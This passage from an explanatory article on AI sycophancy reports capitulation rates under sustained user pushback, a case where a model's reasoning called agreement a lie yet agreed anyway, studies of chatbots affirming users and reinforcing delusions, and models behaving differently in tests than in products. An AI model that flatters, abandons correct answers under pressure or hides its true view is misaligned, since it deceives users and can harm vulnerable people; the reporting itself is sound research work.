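| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% |
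| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% |

In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. DeepSeek correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in at turn 12. In its written reasoning for that turn, it described agreeing as a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply. Among the models whose reasoning the researchers could read, the reasoning still contained the correct answer in 50 to 89 percent of the analyzed turns where a model gave in. A guardian assistant could therefore recognize the man's mistake and still tell him he was right.

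The percentages are probably somewhat too high. They include between two and eight questions per model that the model did not answer correctly at the start. An AI judge decided when a model had given way, and it agreed with a human on 86 percent of a sample of turns. The conversation ended the first time the judge decided this, so a mistake on any of up to 25 turns could end it. Also, few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns, although many might object four or five times to advice they disliked.

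The simulated user was also always wrong, so a model that never changed its position would have scored perfectly. A good guardian has to change its position when the user has a better argument. A fairer test would include users who were right half the time.

Models also take users' side in personal disputes. According to United Nations University, 11 models in a 2026 *Science* study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues affirmed users about 50 percent more often than people did. When an online community had unanimously judged the person asking to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51 percent of the time. These were moral judgments, not factual errors, but someone seeking approval for a bad financial decision may get it in the same way.

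### When agreement feeds a delusion

In the worst cases, chatbots have reinforced delusional beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a support organization, had documented almost 300 cases by early 2026. The paper also presents a mathematical model of how this could happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence.

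A simplified example with made-up numbers shows the danger. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 percent chance that her colleagues are spying on her. She assumes that her chatbot confirms true suspicions 80 percent of the time and false ones 20 percent of the time, so each confirmation should multiply the odds by four. If she treats three confirmations as independent evidence, the odds go from 1 to 4 against to 16 to 1 in favor:

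0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16

16 ÷ (16 + 1) ≈ 0.94

She is now 94 percent sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, its answers gave her no evidence, and she should still be only 20 percent sure.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people whose chatbot use had harmed them. Some believed they had discovered new physics or awakened a conscious machine, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. More than 70 percent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. That figure includes messages that only summarized what the user had said, but 37.5 percent of the chatbots' messages told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, the model that corrected false beliefs in several of the trials,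 but in the trials it had different instructions and users wanted different things from it.

These logs can't show how common such cases are, or how many of the 19 people would have become deluded without a chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of the frequency, based on an AI classification of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed an elaborate story of persecution. About 1 in 2,100 contained signs that a distortion had taken hold, which is probably an underestimate because people rarely come back to report it.

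The rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe potential for distortion. Claude did more harm by endorsing users' existing beliefs than by inventing facts. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion, so a company that trained its assistant on such ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse.

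Sycophancy in long conversations isn't inevitable, and some models do much better than others. *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026) tested how five models respond to a user who shows signs of delusion. 404 Media reports that Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro did worst, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest and grew more cautious as the conversations went on.

But a model may behave differently in researchers' tests than in the product people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's chat interface with the version for software developers, which most researchers test, and found large differences in how they handled delusional and conspiratorial talk. Similarly, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's developer version agreed with fact-checkers more often than the Grok bot on X did.

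The man with the savings might well mention the annuity to the assistant he already uses. If he writes that he has found a guaranteed income for life, it may congratulate him. If he asks what it would cost to leave the contract, it will probably tell him about withdrawal charges. But he wants the assistant to approve, and if he answers each of its objections by pasting in a reply from the insurer's chatbot, it will face the kind of sustained pressure that wore down all four models in the table.
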